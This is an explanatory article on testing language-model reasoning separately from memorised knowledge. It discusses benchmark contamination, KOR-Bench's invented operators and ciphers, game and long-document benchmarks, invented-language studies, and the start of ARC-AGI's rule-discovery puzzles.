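# Measuring reasoning apart from memorised knowledge with invented rules and ciphers

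## Why reasoning is tested with invented rules

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a common word or fragment of a word that is usually a few characters long. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Later stages train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

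When a language model solves a problem that people solve by reasoning, it may be recalling the solution, because its pretraining data includes textbooks, exam papers, puzzle sites and program code. One way to test reasoning separately is to invent a rule, such as an operator, a cipher, an altered alphabet or a game with changed moves. If the rule never occurred in the training data, the model cannot have stored the answers that depend on it.

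### Three routes to a correct answer

MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, includes the question of how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. A solver can reason that 2^24 is an nth power exactly when n divides 24, list the eight divisors of 24, drop the 1 and get 7. Someone who has seen the question before can simply remember 7. A third route, between reasoning and recall, is to apply a memorised procedure for questions of this type, which is to count the divisors of the exponent and subtract one. That procedure works for 2^30 and 3^16, but it gives 7 for 4^24, where the correct count is 9 because 4^24 equals 2^48. All three routes give 7 on the original question, so the answer alone doesn't show which one a solver used.

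A model may well answer this question from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, up to "positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, then wrote a full chain of reasoning that ended in 7, so written reasoning does not prove that the reasoning produced the answer. They then gave a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of every question in the set. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none and answered 2% correctly.

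This problem is called contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It affects the large commercial models too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original human-written fix or of the problem text. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the remark that a parameter of that name was perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which it could only have learned in training.

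Reproducing a test item shows that a model has processed it, but not how much this changed its score. Singh (2026) measured this effect by experiment in *LeakScale*. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a gap and four candidate values, and used a private list to set the right value. Nothing in a task indicated that value, so reasoning could not find it. Singh then trained two copies of each model further, each on the list entries for a different half of the tasks. A copy scored about 25%, the rate of guessing, on tasks whose entries it had not been trained on, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points more on the others. This gain must come from recall, and paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduced it. Changing the database layout or programming interface while keeping the structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The training repeated each entry 32 times, so these figures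 do not estimate the inflation of any real benchmark, but they do show that rewording a test does little to prevent recall. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, also describes experiments in which masked or noised copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same field.

A memorised procedure is harder to detect than memorised text, because the wording of the training and test items need not match. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for "semantic duplicates". These are items that have the same underlying logic as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least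 one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained the model further on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had held back, but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. They call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to unseen items of the same test but not to other tests. The flat score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was near chance on the detective puzzles (28%, against 24% for guessing) and might have stayed there whatever it had learned. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them barely changed MuSR accuracy, so practice with the topic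 alone does not explain the gain.

Fresh questions of an old type therefore leave the third route open. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluation should use tasks a system has not encountered in training or development, with no test item "too closely similar" to anything it has encountered. The paper does not specify how to measure similarity. Invented rules are an attempt to make test items different enough from that earlier material.

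### A worked example

Consider an operator that Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, included in their benchmark of such rules:

A○B = (A + 3B) × (A + B)

The solver reads this definition in the prompt and must calculate 2○1. Substituting 2 for A and 1 for B gives (2 + 3 × 1) × (2 + 1) = 5 × 3 = 15.

The stated rule specifies which sums to build, the factor 3, and that the results are multiplied. It also makes the order of the two numbers matter, since 1○2 is 7 × 3 = 21. The solver must already know that A and B are placeholders, that 3B means three times B, that brackets come first, and that 5 × 3 is 15. The solver also needs the definition to reach 15, because the circle has no settled meaning between two numbers. A test of this sort always relies on prior knowledge, but it adds one piece of information that the model should not have had beforehand and makes the answer depend on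 it.

School exams and mathematics contests have long included questions that define an unfamiliar symbol and ask for a value. A model has therefore almost certainly seen exercises in substituting into a newly defined operator, even if the formula in a test is new to it.

### Four kinds of novelty

What a correct answer shows depends on what was new about the question. A *new instance of a known task* is the least novel kind. Wu and colleagues, for example, generated random arithmetic expressions after the models they were testing had been released, so the problems could not have leaked into the training data. A model cannot have memorised the answers to these problems, but it can solve them with a well-practised procedure, and for arithmetic it presumably does.

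Instances also differ in how new they are. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) sorted chess positions from common to wholly unfamiliar, all under the ordinary rules. In positions with few relevant precedents, models that answered without extended reasoning played at the level of random moves, and all the models proposed illegal moves much more often. Extended reasoning helped, though each token of it improved play less in unfamiliar positions. A model that plays well from a standard opening may therefore be relying more on familiarity with the position than on the rules.

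A *new name for a known rule* changes only the label. If a◇b stands for a^b, then 2◇5 is 32, by ordinary exponentiation. Success shows that the model can link an unfamiliar symbol to its definition and apply that definition throughout the problem. This is useful to measure, but it doesn't show whether the model can carry out an operation it has not practised.

A *new mapping from inputs to outputs* keeps the general procedure but changes the answers. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used addition in base 9 as such a test in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One still adds column by column, but carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, the sum of 15 and 26 is 42, and a model that adds as if in base 10 will make the recognisable mistake of answering 41. A correct answer suggests either that the model's procedure is not tied to base 10 or that the model has also been trained on addition in base 9.

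A *new structure* requires steps, or an arrangement of steps, not found in any familiar task. Suppose that every use of ○ replaces the factor 3 in its own definition with the result just obtained. Then 2○1 is 15 as before, and 1○1 immediately afterwards is (1 + 15) × (1 + 1) = 32, where the fixed definition would give 8. The solver has to keep track of the changing definition as well as substitute numbers into it. Consistent success on rules like this would be the best evidence of the four that a model can build a procedure from a description. It would not be proof, because computer programs are full of quantities that change as the program runs, so the training data contains rules similar to this one too.

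Structural novelty is a matter of degree. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) sets out a finer scale of novelty for puzzles whose rules come from a fixed pool. The lowest level is a new puzzle under a familiar set of rules, followed by a new combination of trained rules, a pair of rules that never occurred together in training, and a rule instance that never occurred in training at all. Even a new rule instance can be partly familiar, because many instances in the pool share components with other rules. An experimenter can place a puzzle on this scale only by knowing what the model trained on, so outsiders have to guess when a commercial model's pretraining data is undisclosed.

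### Stated rules and hidden rules

The example above tests rule application, because the prompt defines ○ and the solver has to use that definition. In a test of rule discovery, the solver isn't given the definition and has to work it out from examples or by experimenting.

Prior knowledge has a legitimate role in discovering a rule that it does not have in applying one, where the definition determines the answer. Suppose the prompt says only that 2○1 = 15, 1○2 = 21 and 1○1 = 8, and asks for 3○1. The original definition fits all three examples and gives 24, but the rule 7A + 13B − 12 also fits them and gives 22. To choose between them, the solver needs more examples or a sense, gained from experience, of which rules people tend to write. A low score on a discovery test is also ambiguous, because the solver may have failed to find the rule, or found it and failed to apply it correctly.

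A further difficulty with asking people to discover rules is that success does not show they have learned them, even when the rules are new to them. Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. In 1967 Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters generated by a small invented grammar, then asked them which of a set of new strings followed the same grammar. They did better than chance without being able to state the rules, and Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar unconsciously. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, disputed this, arguing that memory for pairs and triples of letters accounts for performance on the standard tests. A person who notices that certain pairs recur can accept strings that contain them and reject the others without grasping the whole grammar.

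In 1943 Raymond Cattell sought to separate present reasoning from past learning by dividing adult mental capacity into two kinds. Fluid ability was a general capacity to perceive relations between things "new or old". Crystallised ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which fluid ability had first produced but which no longer needed it. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, shows from their letters that Cattell had adopted and renamed an idea of Donald Hebb's. Cattell held that intelligence tests always measure the two abilities together, and that in adults the best performances rest on the crystallised kind. He had earlier devised a "culture-free" test that had no verbal questions and used worked examples instead of spoken instructions. Invented-rule tests face a similar design problem, but this similarity does not show whether anything in a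 language model corresponds to fluid ability.

### The inference and its weak points

The argument for testing reasoning with invented rules is that the training data cannot contain the answers because the rule is new, so a model that scores far above chance must have worked from the rule. People who read the scores often also infer that a model with a low score reasons badly, but both inferences can be wrong.

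The argument from success depends on the rule being new, which designers can rarely prove. Most training collections are closed to inspection, and even in an open one, such as Olmo 3's, the usual filters miss nearly all duplicates that differ in wording. Some designers do not claim that their rules are new. Wu and colleagues, who set the base-9 additions, say that base 9 is not a novel idea and that they cannot promise it was absent from pretraining. Even a new rule may not stay new after publication. OpenAI warns that public benchmarks, and even their solutions, can end up in training data. Success on a partly familiar rule still has value, but it supports a weaker conclusion because the model may have used a practised procedure.

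A wrong answer is not evidence of weak reasoning if something else caused it. Cattell and colleagues had already split a person's test score into separate terms, including familiarity with tests, closeness to the culture of the test, fatigue, motivation and chance error. In work on language models, an auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A cipher that shifts single letters requires spelling, which is awkward for a system that takes in text as tokens of several letters each. With larger numbers, the operator ○ requires long multiplication. For example, 47○38 is 161 × 85, or 13,685, and a model can apply the definition correctly but get the multiplication wrong.

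The test can also be flawed. OpenAI had engineers review 138 programming tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions for 59.4% of the tasks. For 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and would have rejected many correct solutions.

Some of these causes can be told apart. A comprehension check, an easy question about the changed condition, shows whether the model has understood the rule. A wrong answer can also help identify the cause. If a model gives 21 for 2○1, it has probably swapped the two numbers. If it gives 2, it has probably read the circle as a multiplication sign. If it writes 5 × 3 = 16, it has applied the rule correctly but made an arithmetic error.

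## Benchmarks that state a new rule and ask the model to apply it

The operator ○ is one of 125 rules in KOR-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024. KOR stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning", their term for reasoning in which the answer depends on a stated rule and hardly at all on background knowledge. Each prompt contains one rule and one question about it. The team also formally defined the separation they wanted between reasoning and background knowledge, published summaries of all 125 rules, and reran the questions without the rules, so readers can check how far the benchmark meets its own definition.

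### The construction of KOR-Bench

KOR-Bench has five categories of 25 rules, with ten questions per rule, for a total of 1,250 questions. Operation rules define a mathematical symbol. Logic rules change the notation or definitions of textbook logic. Cipher rules give the steps for encrypting and decrypting a text. Puzzle rules describe word games, number games and grid puzzles. Counterfactual rules describe fictional worlds, and the questions have different answers there than in real life. Other researchers use "counterfactual" more broadly, for any familiar task with one assumption changed.

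To make each rule, Ma and colleagues took a core rule from a textbook, puzzle, field of knowledge or fictional world and described it in plain language. They then redefined or extended it with new symbols, concepts, constraints, steps or story material. For the ciphers, they took uncommon methods from the puzzle sites Braingle and dCode and altered the substitution tables and some of the steps. They used programs to generate the cipher questions and verify the answers, and wrote the story questions by hand.

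In one of the resulting ciphers, the solver replaces a letter with its mirror image in the alphabet (Z for A, Y for B), moves four places forward, then looks up the result in a scrambled alphabet given in the prompt. The letter O becomes L, then P, then N. None of these steps is unusual, but the solver has to apply all three, in order, to every letter.

Human reviewers checked the rules and questions, and the team also tested them on language models. The team suspected that a task was too hard or badly described if models often failed it, and that it was too easy or had leaked into training data if they all solved it. The team revised the tasks repeatedly on this basis. The final benchmark's difficulty therefore reflects choices made in response to the models of the time, so comparisons between categories or conditions are more informative than the overall percentages.

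### What the 2024 scores show

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models. o1-preview was an early model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and GPT-4o was not trained this way. The last two columns come from control experiments in which GPT-4o was not given the rule.

| Category | o1-preview, rule stated | GPT-4o, rule stated | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o, three solved examples, no rule |
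|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 88.8 | 86.0 | 12.8 | 24.8 |
| Logic | 63.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 | 43.2 |
| Cipher | 82.8 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Puzzle | 36.8 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Counterfactual | 92.8 | 92.0 | 9.2 | 60.4 |
| Overall | 72.88 | 58.00 | 12.56 | 29.92 |

o1-mini came second with 70.16% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third with 58.96%. Ciphers and puzzles account for four fifths of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o. The two models scored within three points of each other on operations and stories, and a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, beat both on operations with 93.2%. So applying a short new formula was already a nearly solved problem in 2024. The models differed mainly on rules that require many dependent steps.

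The categories also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. An operation rule averages 51 characters, a cipher rule about 2,400 and a story about 4,600. A cipher answer must match the key exactly, so one wrong letter makes it incorrect, while every story question is multiple choice. One story question asks for the most reliable way to preserve food for a long time and offers refrigeration, heating, burial and "Iceburst Stone". The text, based on the anime *Attack on Titan*, describes the stone as extremely cold and valuable for preservation. The model has to find that description and use it instead of prior knowledge about refrigerators, which takes less reasoning than most of the ciphers.

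Published scores for later models are hard to trace. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a KOR-Bench accuracy of 79.3%, which is higher than o1-preview's overall score. Its summary doesn't include the model or the settings, and it lists another KOR-Bench entry under Korean-language reasoning, perhaps because the acronym was misread. The 79.3% is therefore weak evidence of progress and doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

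### Where the cipher solutions failed

To find out which steps caused the errors, Ma and colleagues chose five ciphers that models often got wrong and broke their solutions into sub-steps of nine types. Each prompt included the correct result of the previous sub-step, so earlier errors could not affect later sub-steps. In the cipher described above, for example, the model receives the letter L in the second prompt and only has to shift it to P.

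This analysis covered 16 models but not o1-preview. The models made relatively few errors when they divided a text into blocks or converted letters to a standard code such as ASCII. They made more when they shifted letters or looked them up in a table, and many when they had to calculate. Error rates were close to 100% for rotating data and for filling in or reading out a grid under certain conditions. Ma and colleagues concluded that spatial operations are a bottleneck.

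That conclusion may rest on very few rules. Only one of the five ciphers has the solver write letters through the holes of an overlay and then turn the overlay, and that cipher is probably the source of most of the grid steps. A language model must also represent the turning grid as lines of text, which is an auxiliary demand. The near-total failure shows that the models could not carry out the step in this form, but not whether they had misunderstood the rule.

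A second experiment tested whether models could correct themselves. After each wrong answer, the researchers told the model it was wrong and asked again, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by 10.36% on average. The correction rate was highest on the story questions, where models fixed 44.05% of their errors in the first round. But a model told that its choice was wrong has only three options left, so guessing alone would fix a third of its errors. Much of the improvement on these questions could therefore come from guessing among the remaining options.

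Ma and colleagues also placed two or three rules in the same prompt with a single question. GPT-4o answered 31.2% of these prompts correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.2%, well below their scores with one rule. The prompts also required a different answer format, so the difficulty of selecting the relevant rule may not explain the whole drop.

### The same questions without their rules

Removing the rules lowers scores sharply on most of KOR-Bench, which indicates that background knowledge is not enough to answer those questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 86.0% to 12.8% on operations and from 42.8% to 0.8% on ciphers. A model cannot recall these answers, because they depend on the rules as well as the question.

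Puzzles are the exception. GPT-4o scored 16.8% with the rules and 12.8% without them, a difference of ten questions out of 250. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.8% with the rules, 8.4% without them, and 15.2% with three solved examples instead of the rules. The likely reason is that models can recognise the puzzles from the questions alone. For example, one question asks how many steps it takes to get from HEAD to TALE, which anyone familiar with word ladders would recognise. The puzzle category mostly measures skill at known types of puzzle, so its low scores are not evidence that models struggle with new rules.

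Some of the correct answers on the logic questions may be guesses, since 60% of those questions are multiple choice. Even so, GPT-4o's score nearly doubled when it had the rule.

On the story questions, GPT-4o scored 9.2% without the text, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it picked the real-life answer 81.6% of the time. Since background knowledge leads the model to wrong answers on these questions, its score of 92.0% with the text looks like strong evidence that it was using the text.

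The condition with three solved examples weakens that evidence. GPT-4o scored 60.4% on the story questions without the account of the world, after seeing only three other questions and answers about it. Those examples are unlikely to have contained most of the facts it needed. It may have recognised the fictional world and remembered the facts. It may also have noticed that the correct option tends to be the one that sounds invented, as "Iceburst Stone" does beside refrigeration and heating. The same shortcuts were available when it did have the account.

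### The definition of knowledge orthogonality

Ma and colleagues define their target property using a question Q, its answer A, the rule R and the background knowledge K that a model gained in pretraining, excluding common sense. P(Q → A | R), shortened to P(R), is the strength of the belief that A answers Q given the rule alone. The definition also uses P(K), the corresponding value for knowledge alone, and P(R, K), the value for rule and knowledge together.

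A task is knowledge-orthogonal if it meets several conditions. The rule must be logically self-contained and independent of K. Knowledge may help or hinder, but must not play a central part. And correctness must depend on the rule far more than on knowledge:

P(R, K) ≈ P(R) ≫ P(K)

The influence of knowledge is measured by the knowledge impact factor, β:

β = (P(R, K) − P(R)) / P(R)

Suppose a solver with only the rule would be right with probability 0.50, and adding background knowledge raises this to 0.55. Then β is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, a relative increase of a tenth. If adding knowledge instead lowers the probability to 0.30, β is −0.20 / 0.50 = −0.40. The definition also includes the equation P(R, K) = P(R) × (1 + β), which only rearranges the formula for β.

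Ma and colleagues allow β to lie anywhere between −1 and a "very small positive number", ε. They do not give ε a value, so it is unclear whether a task with a β of 0.10 qualifies. Because β is a ratio, the same gain in probability could also keep an easy task within the definition but exclude a hard one. A gain of 0.05 gives a β of about 0.06 if the starting probability is 0.90, but 1.00 if it is 0.05.

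Negative values of β contradict the definition. A β of −0.40 is within the permitted range, but it means that P(R, K) is 0.30 and P(R) is 0.50, and the definition requires these to be approximately equal. Permitting interference makes sense because a model that gives the right answer against its background knowledge is probably using the rule, as in the story questions. To include such tasks consistently, the definition would have to drop the requirement of approximate equality when β is negative.

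More seriously, nobody can measure β. The ordinary test estimates P(R, K), and the questions-only test estimates P(K). Measuring P(R) would require a model that can read and apply the rule but has no background knowledge. No such model exists, because models learn to read through the same pretraining that gives them background knowledge.

The questions-only test cannot fill this gap, because knowledge that is useless without the rule may still be essential for applying it. On ciphers, GPT-4o's results give 0.428 for P(R, K) and 0.008 for P(K). These results fit a P(R) of 0.40 or 0.10 equally well. At 0.40, β would be 0.07 and the ciphers would nearly satisfy the definition, but at 0.10, β would be 3.28 and they would fail it badly.

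Ma and colleagues' error analysis includes a question that requires both the stated rule and prior knowledge. The rule defines a¢b as log_b a + log_a b, and the question asks for 9¢243. A model needs the rule to know that ¢ involves logarithms, and it must already know how to evaluate them. The correct answer is 2/5 + 5/2 = 29/10. The model set up the sum correctly but took the first logarithm to be 1/2.

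Another error casts doubt on whether the rules are self-contained. The model had to calculate 2○3○4, but the definition of ○ covers only two numbers at a time. It started on the right, calculating 3○4 as 105 and then 2○105 as 33,919. The answer key gives 3,953, the result of working left to right. Ma and colleagues classify the answer as an error in the order of operations, but the rule given with the question does not specify an order. The model applied the definition correctly both times and was marked wrong for not following a convention it was expected to bring from ordinary arithmetic.

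### How new the rules are

Ma and colleagues write that they modified the rules so that the rules would not appear in common pretraining data. Their published summaries suggest that they changed some rules much more than others.

At least seven of the 25 operation rules give a new symbol to a standard operation. For example, ◇ means exponentiation, and £ means the symmetric difference of two sets, which contains the elements that belong to exactly one of them, so {1, 2, 3} £ {3, 4} is {1, 2, 4}. Others stand for the larger or smaller of two numbers, a complex number made from its two parts, a double integral, and two common operations on the matching entries of two matrices. The formula for ○ is more arbitrary, as is a rule that gives 24 whenever neither number is a multiple of the other.

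The other categories also stay close to their sources. The logic rules include a list of fallacies under new names, but the names are hardly disguised. Affirming the consequent, for example, becomes "AffCons Method". The "Custom Multi-tap Phone Code" assigns letters to keys as old mobile phones did. Only the notation differs, with 2^1 standing for A, the first letter on key 2. The puzzle rules include Sudoku, Minesweeper and anagrams. The 25 fictional worlds all come from existing films, books, games and television series, including *Harry Potter*, *Star Wars* and *Pokémon*, which have been written about extensively online.

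Ma and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that background knowledge may assist the reasoning as long as it does not decide the answer. They acknowledge that the operation questions require familiarity with ordinary mathematics, and they compare the solver to a person who learns a new game "nearly" from scratch. By that standard, even ◇ is a legitimate rule, because nobody can work out 2◇5 without being told what the symbol means.

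The questions-only results show that a model cannot directly recall the answers to the operation and cipher questions. They do not rule out that it has memorised a procedure, which is all that a rule such as ◇ requires. KOR-Bench distinguishes applying a rule from recalling an answer in three or perhaps four of its five categories, but not from using a practised method.

### Games with newly generated positions

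*KORGym* (2025) presents a platform of 51 games, modelled on KOR-Bench. To guard against leaked questions, a program generates each starting position from a seed number. Some games require a single answer. In others, the model makes a move, sees the new position and continues for up to 100 rounds. The researchers tested 19 language models, using 50 positions for each single-answer game and 20 for each multi-round game.

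The positions are new, but many of the games have familiar rules, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, Tetris, Snake, 2048, Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. *KORGym* describes games as scenarios that pretraining data rarely contains, which is hard to reconcile with this list. One of the 19 tested models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, had also played games during its later training, including mazes and Sudoku, which are both on the platform. It came fourth. The researchers present this as evidence that such training improves reasoning, but some of the benefit may come from practice at the games in the test.

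The scores measure how each model did relative to the others, not its success rate. For each game, the researchers gave 0 to the weakest model and 1 to the strongest and placed the others in between. If success rates on a maze ranged from 10% to 30%, a model that solved 20% would receive 0.5. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 82, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79, while GPT-4o scored 22. A score of 82 therefore means that o3-mini was usually near the top of this group, and the score could change if another model were added. Claude 3.7 scored 62 with extended reasoning and 35 without it, so a longer chain of thought helped a lot when the rules stayed the same.

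The researchers also tested whether familiar methods hinder the models. They sorted the models' solutions into four styles: writing program code, setting up equations, invoking a named algorithm, and reasoning in ordinary language. They then forbade one style at a time. Average scores rose, and the researchers attributed this to models relying too heavily on patterns from pretraining. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because forbidding equations left most models' scores unchanged or lower, and GPT-4o started from about 2% on the selected games, so even a large percentage change in its score is small in absolute terms.

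### Long documents with new content

KOR-Bench rules are mostly shorter than a page. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer material, and a model must learn from a document before it can solve tasks about it. The benchmark has 500 documents and 1,899 tasks, with an average input of about 10,400 tokens. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each document and its tasks. Some documents are entirely invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a new programming language. Others alter real material, for example by changing a scientific definition. A third group contains real information that is obscure or very recent, and it will become less novel as newer models train on it.

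One document describes the software for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that this function does not exist and refused to use it, as its instructions required. But its alternative plan left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone to send or where. The response met two of the task's four criteria, so it failed.

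When Dou and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2026, they reported results for ten leading models. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5.1, solved only 18.1%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures do not show what is possible now.

Strict marking accounts for much of the low scores. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a solution must meet all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, and the criteria were independent, it would solve only about 25% of tasks. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model could score near 24% while getting most of the details right.

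Strict marking also affects the control experiment, in which Dou and colleagues ran the tasks without the documents and the model solved fewer than 1%. They take this as confirmation that the tasks depend on the documents. The result shows that background knowledge is rarely enough for a complete solution. But a model that could meet 70% of the criteria from background knowledge alone would still solve only about 0.3% of tasks, on the same assumption of independence. The proportion of criteria met without the documents would better measure how much prior knowledge contributes.

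The errors seem to have several causes besides weak reasoning. Among GPT-5.1's failed solutions, 55.3% ignored relevant content in the document, 61.5% misapplied it and 35.3% broke formatting instructions, and many did more than one of these. All the models did worse as the input grew longer. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Scores also depended on the kind of rule. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks when the document set out legal or regulatory provisions, but most solved fewer than 15% when it introduced a new mathematical system. Both kinds of document state their rules explicitly, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference. Models may be better at locating and applying the right provision than at building a proof from unfamiliar definitions.

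### Invented languages and a search for their rules

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, searched training data to support their claim to novelty, which none of these three benchmarks does. Their title refers to a well-known description of language models as systems that string words together by statistical likelihood without regard to meaning. To test a strong version of this view, they described fictional languages whose correct sentences would be very unlikely in ordinary text. They gave no examples of the output and avoided rules that call for counting or mathematics, which removes some of the extra demands that complicate KOR-Bench. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five systems: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning.

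One group of tasks controls for the possibility that a model produces strange text simply because the prompt contains it. In the baseline condition, the model writes an ordinary English story. In the second, the prompt lists pairs of letters that are rare in English but asks for an ordinary story. In the third, the prompt presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in it. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0% of all letter pairs in the baseline stories, 0.2% when the prompt only listed them, and 56.6% when it told the model to use them. OLMo and Qwen with extended reasoning showed the same pattern. For Llama, which had no training in following instructions, the last two conditions did not reliably differ.

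The hardest tasks ask for a translation from one invented language to another under 15 or more constraints. In one of them, the ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, where -jx marks the past. A model that copies the ending will turn a past event into a future one. All five systems produced answers closer to the answer key than random strings were. This is easy to do because this prompt and its answer share many characters, so text copied from the prompt would also be closer than a random string.

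A second translation task removes this advantage because its answer shares no characters with the prompt. Where the prompt has the word "two", for example, the answer needs the digit 2. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with extended reasoning reached a median similarity of 0.65 and sometimes matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were 0. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that a language model can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction against the statistics of ordinary text, and one system's success is enough for that conclusion. They do not claim that models do so reliably or understand language as people do.

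The number of constraints does not fully explain which tasks were hard. Writing a story in rare letter pairs involves one main constraint, but most systems did worse on it than on adding an irrelevant, specially marked verb beside each verb of an English sentence. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models struggle when they cannot use familiar forms of expression. They caution that the comparison is exploratory and that each task has its own scoring method.

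To check that the rules were new, the team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. Only one phrase turned up, at most four times in any collection, and always in an unrelated context. They also tested whether word sequences in those collections would predict the correct translations. Only one of the 12 versions of the translation prompts led to a token from the right answer, and that token was in the wrong place.

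This is better evidence of novelty than a designer's assurance, but a search for exact phrases misses the same idea in other words, as the filters in Spiesberger and colleagues' study did. The search could also cover only public collections, including OLMo's. OLMo's success with the rare letter pairs is therefore the best-supported case of a model following a rule that was new to it. Qwen was the system that did well on the hardest translation task, but its developers have not published its training data.

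## Tests in which the rule must be discovered

In KOR-Bench, the prompt states the rule and the solver only has to apply it. Some researchers consider applying a rule the easier part of reasoning and test rule discovery instead. The best-known tests of rule discovery are the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019 while working at Google.

### The argument for measuring learning

AI researchers have often judged machines by their skill at tasks such as chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may play well because its programmers wrote the strategy into it, or because it trained on a huge number of games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can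 reach any level of skill at a task, so that skill doesn't show how well the system would handle a task they had not prepared it for.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. At the core of the definition is a ratio, averaged over many tasks:

difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

The top term is larger when the task goes further beyond what the system has already seen. Chollet expresses all three terms through algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after three examples and the other after three million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

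No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the ratio for a real language model. The test that Chollet published with the definition instead limits the terms in the denominator, by giving only a few examples per puzzle and presupposing only "Core Knowledge", the grasp of objects, simple geometry and small numbers that children acquire very early. But the score is the percentage of correct answers, with no adjustment for what a model learned in pretraining, which the definition would count as prior knowledge or experience. A system can therefore score highly without being efficient in Chollet's sense.

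The definition has critics. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. The second objection matters more here, because a model can acquire that aptitude through practice.

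### A puzzle with two possible rules

Each puzzle described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) has two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three, and each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out how inputs become outputs, then has two attempts to draw the complete output for a new input.

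Language models usually receive the grids as numbers. Here is a miniature puzzle made up for illustration, in which 0 is the background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

```
Pair 1             Pair 2             New input
0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 3 0
3 0 0 →  3 3 3     0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0    0 0 0     6 0 0    6 6 6     0 0 0
```

In both pairs, a single coloured cell becomes a line of the same colour. One possible rule is "fill the row that contains the coloured cell", which turns the top row of the new input into 3 3 3. Another is "extend the coloured cell to the right-hand edge", which gives 0 3 3. Both rules fit the two pairs because the coloured cell starts at the left edge in each.

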